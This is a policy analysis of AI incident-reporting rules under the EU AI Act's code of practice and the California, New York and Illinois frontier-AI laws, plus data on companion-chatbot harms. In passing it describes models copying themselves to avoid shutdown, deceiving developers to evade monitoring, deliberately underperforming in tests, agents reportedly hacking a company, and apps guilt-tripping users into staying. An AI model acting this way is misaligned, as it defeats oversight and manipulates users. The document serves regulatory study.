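
The case for delay is convincing for requirements on design and testing, where a company could spend heavily on one approach and then find that the standards demand another. It is much weaker for incident reporting, because a provider can report that its system has contributed to a death without a technical standard. Providers do have to know whether their systems are high-risk, and the draft guidelines on that appeared less than three months before the original date, but many systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, were always clearly high-risk.

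The missing authorities were an obstacle, but the Commission could have received the reports itself until each country was ready. A temporary duty limited to deaths, serious injuries and clear discrimination would have produced few reports at first. It would also have given the Commission 16 months of real cases to help it decide what "large scale" should mean.

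## The EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act sets a second duty to report serious incidents, which already applies. It covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whatever their customers use the models for. The company that trained the language model inside a CV-screening tool may therefore have had a duty to report since August 2025, although the tool's maker will have none until December 2027 at the earliest.

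### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that arises specifically from a general-purpose model's capabilities, when these match or exceed those of the leading models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Performing that many would take 10,000 chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a little less than 12 days.

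The threshold may soon cover too many models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of part of the EU's code of practice, opens with a statement from the experts who chaired the drafting. They wrote the rules for 5 to 15 providers but cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Most would be well behind the leading models by then. The chairs want the European Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to show that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced.

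### Article 55 and the code

Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, test the models by attacking them, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply with EU AI rules*, 2025).

The Act leaves the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Only its safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, and companies may comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

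The Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list either.

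Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The code also affects companies that don't sign, because it informs how the Commission judges their alternatives to it, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

### Four compulsory risks and a longer list

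Every signatory must assess four risks. The examples in the table are invented.

| Risk | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making such attacks or accidents much easier or more damaging | A model helps an amateur grow a dangerous virus |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | A model copies itself to outside servers to avoid being switched off |
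| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks | A model finds and exploits flaws in hundreds of water companies |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | A model secretly talks millions of voters round, one at a time |

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, illegal or false content, and harm to infrastructure, public mental health, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and the welfare of non-humans.

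A company has to consider these subjects, but it can decide that a risk isn't systemic and stop assessing it. To count as systemic, a risk has to meet the Act's three conditions. The code suggests other signs to look for, such as harm that spreads quickly, is hard to reverse or grows with the number of users.

The easiest way for a company to exclude a risk is to argue that it fails the condition of being specific to the most advanced capabilities. Suppose a provider finds that some users have become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. Public mental health is on the list, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could do widespread harm. But people also become attached to much weaker chatbots, so the provider could argue that the risk doesn't come from its model's advanced capabilities. It could make the same argument about discrimination in hiring, which simple software can also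 cause.

The code barely explains why the four risks are compulsory, citing only their nature, their sources and international approaches to AI risk. The likely reason is that they clearly grow with a model's capabilities and could do enormous damage before anyone could respond. Manipulation fits this description least well because it could work slowly. That seems a good reason to make it compulsory, since a company looking for sudden disasters might otherwise leave it out.

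### From a risk to a tier

Suppose a company is about to release a model and has to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The company, its risk tiers and its results are invented, but the steps come from the code.

The identification step is short for this risk because the company can't leave it out, but the company must write scenarios for how the harm could happen. In one scenario, a campaign group uses the model to hold private conversations with two million voters before a referendum, without telling them they are talking to an AI.

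In the analysis, the company gathers outside evidence, such as research on persuasion and records of past incidents. It tests the model, works out how the scenario could unfold step by step, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a position on a grid or a word such as "moderate", so the code doesn't require the precision of a probabilistic risk assessment.

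Tests must be realistic, so the company's testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, such as a campaign group that might retrain it on persuasive conversations or strip out its safeguards. Testers must also guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. The code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the company has searched for qualified ones and found none, or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process.

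The company compares the results with risk tiers, which are capability levels it defined in advance. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For risks outside the compulsory four, a company may use another kind of criterion if tiers don't suit the risk. Manipulation is one of the four, so the company must define measurable tiers for it.

The code does not specify the tiers. A company might base them on an experiment in which some participants discuss an unfamiliar policy proposal with the model and others discuss an unrelated subject. Researchers would then compare support for the proposal in the two groups.

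| Tier | Increase in support for the proposal | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 5 percentage points | Usage rules, and checks for networks of fake accounts |
| 2 | From 5 to less than 15 points | Blocks on mass political messaging, and identity checks for large customers |
| 3 | 15 points or more | No release until outside evaluators have tested new safeguards |

In the first trial, with 1,000 people in each group, support is 53% among those who talked to the model and 50% among the rest. The difference of 3 points suggests tier 1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the model could be in tier 2. The code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. The company can adopt the safeguards for tier 2 or run a larger trial. If a trial with 10,000 people in each group gave the same result, the interval would run from 1.6 to 4.4 points,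 with its upper end just below the threshold.

The margin also has to account for uncertainty that a bigger sample can't reduce. The model may become more capable after release if the company gives it new tools, and results from a ten-minute experiment may poorly predict the effects of a month of daily conversation.

A tier 1 result can still matter a great deal. If the model talked to two million voters and raised support by 3 points, 60,000 of them would move from no to yes, enough to reverse a defeat by fewer than 120,000 votes. The tiers measure the effect of one conversation, but the harm also depends on the number of conversations. The code lets companies add estimates of risk to a tier's definition, and they probably should do so for manipulation.

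### The decision to release

The company may release the model only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to withdraw it.

The company makes this judgement itself, as providers of high-risk systems do under Article 9. It sets out its tiers and criteria in a document called a framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

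For each model, the company sends the AI Office a report with its test results, its reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the day of release, and the company doesn't have to wait for approval. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days late, provided it sends an interim version first. In that case, the public could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete results.

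### Monitoring after release

Once the model is on the market, the company has to look for signs that the risk is no longer acceptable. The code suggests collecting users' feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching public forums for patterns of misuse. In the referendum case, the company could look for thousands of accounts sending similar political instructions. This would be much harder if the company had published the model's weights, because a campaign group could then run the model on its own computers.

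The company must also give enough independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 working days. The company does not have to provide this access if its model is no riskier than an earlier one.

Companies must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one is less than a month away. They must also update it if an incident or near miss undermines their reasons for accepting a risk. The six-monthly update could help the AI Office notice a harm that grows without a dramatic event. But an unchanged model can do more damage as more people use it. In that case, the exception would remove the regular update when the AI Office needed it.

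### Deadlines and reports

Article 55 of the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code sets the deadlines in days for general-purpose models. The table compares them with those for high-risk systems.

| Harm | Code: first report | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
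| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Not listed |
| A person's death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. If hackers wreck a water company's control system on 1 June, and the police tell an AI provider on 20 June that the hackers used its model, the first report is due by 22 June. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model led to the harm.

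The first report covers when the incident began and ended, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report. Dates can be approximate, which helps when a harm has no clear beginning.

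Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risks. A final report is due within 60 days of that point. It adds a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, and describes any related patterns the company has found, such as a series of near misses.

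For example, if a company learns on 1 March that its model contributed to a death, its first report is due by 11 March. If it reports on that day, it must send updates by 8 April and 6 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information the code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) records that the Commission aimed to make reporting consistent and transparent. The law firm act legal suggests that the form should clearly show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This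 would help an official who receives several reports about the same incident.

### Whether a stolen model is a serious incident

Under the code's list of deadlines, a company appears to have five days to report that someone has copied a leading model's weights from its servers, even if nobody has yet used the copy to do harm. The Act alone may not require a report, because its definition of a serious incident requires one of four kinds of harm, and the theft of a file doesn't clearly fit any of them. The company could call the theft serious harm to property, although it still has the original weights.

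Even a signatory could argue that it has no duty to report the theft, because the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. On a narrow reading, a cybersecurity breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the Act's four harms, and the code merely shortens some deadlines. For example, a report on a cyberattack that destroyed a factory's machines would be due in 5 days instead of 15.

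The wider reading, under which a breach alone is enough, seems better for companies that have signed. The code lists a breach as a separate outcome, alongside death and damage to infrastructure, and gives it its own deadline. The code's terms are also meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A regulator that learns of stolen weights only after someone has used them to attack a hospital can no longer help prevent that attack.

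But a voluntary code can't add a fifth harm to the Act. A signatory that hides the theft of its model's weights breaks its commitment and weakens its claim to be complying with Article 55, but the Commission would probably have to show that it had broken the Act itself to penalise it. Meta, which never made the commitment, has a stronger case for not reporting a theft. If the European Union wants every provider to report stolen weights, it should add weight theft to the Act's definition.

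The definition is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because it refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI "system", while Article 55 regulates models. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", which suggests that an accident during testing can count. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties by themselves. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't cover Article 55. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models was reportable but that future ones may not be.

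### What the AI Office can check

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, test their models and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

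These powers matter because so much of the evidence comes from the companies. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. GovAI finds that companies assess and report biological risks using different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results even if every company reports honestly.

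*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a public taxonomy of companies' choices, such as what they count as safe and when they stop testing. The choices would stay with the companies. In the manipulation example, anyone could see that one company had set its second tier at 5 points and a competitor at 15. This would make it harder to choose a lenient threshold unnoticed, but the AI Office would still have to decide whether 15 points was too high.

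## California, New York and Illinois laws on catastrophic risk

Three US states have set numerical thresholds for harm in law, whereas the EU's code lets each company decide what level of harm is unacceptable. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. There is no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general US duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm.

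### Who has to comply in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

SB 53 классifies a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a risk framework. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the law sets penalties only for large ones, so it provides no fine for a start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money, has little revenue and fails to report an incident.

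### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

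- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording about human oversight narrows the definition of catastrophic risk considerably. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on hospital computers that does $2 billion of damage, the attack probably falls outside the definition because it has human oversight. The same attack probably qualifies if the criminals give the model a target and leave it to work alone. The EU code treats both as cyber offence.

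The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from the federal government's lawful activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Most economic and psychological harm falls outside the definition too. If AI trading programs set off a stock market crash, the fall in share prices wouldn't count, because the law excludes lost equity value from property damage. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is excluded because it doesn't arise from a single incident and involves none of the three kinds of conduct.

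### The four critical safety incidents

| Critical safety incident | Harm needed before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission | One death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | One death or bodily injury |
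| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The 50-person threshold therefore applies to only some reportable incidents. If a developer loses control of a model and one person breaks an arm as a result, the developer has to report it, though the law doesn't define "loss of control". Of the four types of reportable incident, only deception by a model can provide a warning before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

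Summaries of SB 53 disagree about whether property damage counts when someone steals a model's weights, probably because the law defines a critical safety incident twice. The definition that governs reporting, in the Business and Professions Code, covers a theft that "results in death or bodily injury", and Mayer Brown (2025) uses this wording. The definition in the Labor Code's whistleblower chapter adds "damage to, or loss of, property", according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

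The reporting definition determines what companies must report, so property damage from stolen weights does not by itself require a report, though it could if it exceeded $1 billion and met the other conditions for a catastrophic risk. The wider definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower chapter protects, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents.

### Reporting an incident in California

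A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state's form has to collect only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's.

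Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries give the state some regular information even if nothing goes wrong, but they cover only the risks a company has chosen to assess.

The public won't see the incident reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The office can pass them to the governor, legislators, other state agencies or the federal government, though even legislators' copies may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary without company names. If it reviews only one or two incidents in a year, it may struggle to describe them usefully without revealing who was involved.

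A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its revenue in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The same maximum applies to a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

### How New York moved to California's text

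New York's legislature first passed a much tougher law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

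Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign New York's bill in December 2025 only after legislators accepted what City & State New York (2025) describes as essentially a rewrite based on California's law. The amendment became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, first version | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
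| People dead or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Stolen weights | If someone is hurt | If the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | If someone is hurt | If someone is hurt |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
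| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's amended law has a lower casualty threshold than the first version but a narrower reporting duty. The first version required companies to report events such as stolen weights, unauthorised use of a model and the critical failure of a safety control, even if nobody was hurt, when the event was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law covers only the four incidents on California's list. California had also considered a higher threshold. A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

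The amended law keeps New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it has (New York State Senate, 2026). California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If a developer learns at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027 that a model it lost control of has injured a technician, its New York report is due by 9 a.m. on March 4 and its California report by March 16. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life.

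### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The act copies California's definitions and has a 72-hour deadline like New York's. All three states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

The Illinois law's main addition is an independent audit. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside firm each year to check whether the developer is following the law's rules on risk frameworks and transparency. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The law is the first in the US to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate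 Frontier AI* (2026).

The duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028 in Illinois, a year after the duty to report incidents.

All three states can let a company follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

### The frameworks that companies must publish

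A frontier AI framework is a large developer's written procedure for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In California, it must cover ten subjects. These include:

- the thresholds for deciding that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards that apply once a model reaches a threshold
- the use of outside assessors
- the protection of unreleased weights from theft
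- the response to critical safety incidents
- the risks from using models inside the company, including models that get round oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and explain any important change within 30 days of making it. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

The state does not choose the thresholds or the safeguards, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that promises to have outsiders test every model breaks the law if it skips a test, but one that promises only to consider outside tests would not break the law by skipping the same test. New York's law may limit this a little, because it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's requires them to describe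 only how they approach it.

AI companies' own documents also use the phrase "catastrophic risk" differently from legislators and law firms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. By 2025, Anthropic relied mainly on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 also used capability levels, including one for harmful manipulation, and put no number on severe harm.

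OpenAI's financial figure was at least a hundred times the states' $1 billion, and its casualty figure was at least about twenty times theirs. The state laws require a company's framework to address a model that could help someone kill 60 people, but a company that planned only for disasters on OpenAI's scale could overlook such a model. Capability thresholds partly avoid this problem, because a model that can help make a biological weapon may be dangerous whether an attack kills 60 people or 60,000. However, they make it harder for outsiders to tell how much harm a company is prepared to risk.

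### Three invented events

In the first event, a terrorist group uses a frontier model's expert advice to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. The agent kills 49 people and seriously injures nobody else. In the second, a model repeatedly gives the wrong dose for a common heart drug, and 60 people in different towns die over a year. In the third, hackers copy a model's weights, with no known harm.

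| Event | The three state laws | New York's first version | EU code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 deaths in one attack | Probably no report | Probably 72 hours, as unauthorised use | 10 days |
| 60 deaths over a year | No report | Probably no report | 10 days for each death |
| Stolen weights, no known harm | No report | 72 hours, if the theft shows an increased risk | 5 days, on the wider reading |

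The nerve agent attack killed 49 people, two short of the threshold, since "more than 50" means at least 51. Serious injuries also count, though, and a real attack that killed 49 people would almost certainly seriously injure at least two more. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm passes the threshold, but a regulator could argue that it materialised here because the attack could easily have killed more people. If the developer had lost control of the model, a single death would have been enough.

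The 60 heart-drug deaths exceed the threshold of 50 but don't come from a single incident, though a lawyer might argue that releasing the faulty model was one. Even if the deaths counted as a single incident, the state laws probably wouldn't require a report, because bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct on the list.

The developer has to report the theft only if it leads to an injury and the developer finds out about that injury, which could be a year later. If the model had instead copied its own weights by deceiving the company's monitors, the developer might have to report it at once under the rule on deception.

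### Whether the threshold should be so high

Supporters of the state laws favour disclosure over detailed safety rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes California's approach as collecting evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. This is a good argument against telling companies exactly how to build their models, but it doesn't show that they should report so few incidents, since a government needs reports to collect that evidence.

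A high threshold has advantages too. Deaths are easy to count, so companies and regulators should disagree less than they would over the EU's term "large scale". The threshold also spares a small state office trivial reports. The first version of New York's law listed "unauthorized use" of a model, so a cautious company might have reported every user who bypassed a content filter. Because the duty to report starts when a company discovers an incident, a broad duty could discourage companies from looking for problems.

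The clarity is only partial, though, because someone still has to decide whether a model "materially" contributed to the deaths. The burden also seems small, since few companies train models this large and California's form has four short items. By comparison, NHTSA expects thousands of crash reports a year.

The main objection is that a report triggered by 51 deaths arrives after the disaster. The authorities would already know about the deaths, though perhaps not that a model had helped cause them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but California concluded that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now considers the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin,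 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help if companies didn't report incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits partly address this objection, but they cover the rules on frameworks and transparency, not the separate section on incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

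The states could keep the 50-person figure for deciding which risks a framework must cover and use a lower threshold for incident reports. Stolen weights and a model's escape from a test are specific events that a company can recognise, and they should be rare enough that the reports wouldn't overwhelm anyone. Since the reports are confidential, a company could disclose a theft without revealing its weaknesses to other hackers. New York may not need a new law to lower its reporting threshold, because its amended act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements.

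## Companion chatbots and changes in users' behaviour

The state laws on catastrophic risk don't cover people who grow dependent on a chatbot, and companion chatbots aren't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Several governments have written separate rules for them. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Companies market Replika and Character.ai for companionship, and some people use general assistants such as ChatGPT the same way.

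### Five kinds of behavioural harm

Laws and company policies name five main harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines emotional dependence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues define reinforced delusions and loss of judgement in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The EU AI Act defines manipulation, and China's rules, summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), cover self-harm.

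| Harm | Definition | Whose definition | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed choice and lead to a harmful decision | EU AI Act | Persuasion experiments, audits of apps |
| Emotional dependence | Exclusive attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations | OpenAI | Questionnaires, signs of attachment in messages |
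| Reinforced delusions | The chatbot confirms a delusional belief, such as a government plot against the user | Anthropic | Share of conversations |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Content that encourages, glorifies or implies self-harm or suicide | China | Tests of replies to users in crisis |
| Loss of one's own judgement | The user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions | Anthropic | Share of conversations |

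Each harm can occur without the others. Someone with no attachment to a chatbot may still let it write every message in a divorce.

The measures also differ widely. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which participants filled in questionnaires that scored loneliness from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5. Researchers can use such questionnaires to see whether a group's average has changed, but a regulator can't work out from a rise of 0.1 how many people came to harm.

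*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps used tactics such as making them feel guilty for leaving. The tactics kept people engaged for longer, which is good evidence of manipulation but not of lasting harm.

### OpenAI's weekly rates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of three problems in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the rates into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

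| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because one user can show several signs. For suicide risk, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

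OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change these numbers a lot. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 630. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it adds about 1,000 people, so most of the flagged users are false positives and the apparent rate is 0.16% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI's post doesn't give its detector's error rates.

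The rates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, because some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and OpenAI had no comparison group. ChatGPT's replies to these people are closer to a measure of harm. OpenAI estimates that an update that month cut undesirable replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance, but it doesn't give the starting rates. If 10% of the 1.2 million people with suicidal intent had been getting an undesirable reply each week, a 65% cut would leave 42,000 people still getting one, compared with 4,200 if the starting rate had been 1%.

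Experts don't always agree on what a bad reply is. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing new models.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They asked whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly rated the potential for harm.

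To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For false beliefs, for example, the rating is mild if Claude doesn't correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
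|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user's moral judgement was distorted | None found |

The signs of actual harm matter most for incident reporting. They appeared in roughly 720 conversations involving false beliefs and 270 involving users' actions. Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements after Claude had endorsed their conspiracy theories. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it immediately. People who regret a message may complain about it, but a reporting system that relies on complaints would miss most of those who adopted a false belief, because they went on believing it.

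The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A company's overall rate could therefore fall simply because more programmers used its chatbot.

Conversations with at least moderate potential for harm got more approval from users than the average conversation. Companies that train models on users' ratings may therefore be rewarding harmful replies. Such conversations also became more common in feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed or different people began sending feedback.

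The study's accuracy check was lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, because users don't always come back to report regret. That is plausible, but wrongly flagged conversations would inflate the figures. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user whose dependence grew over months.

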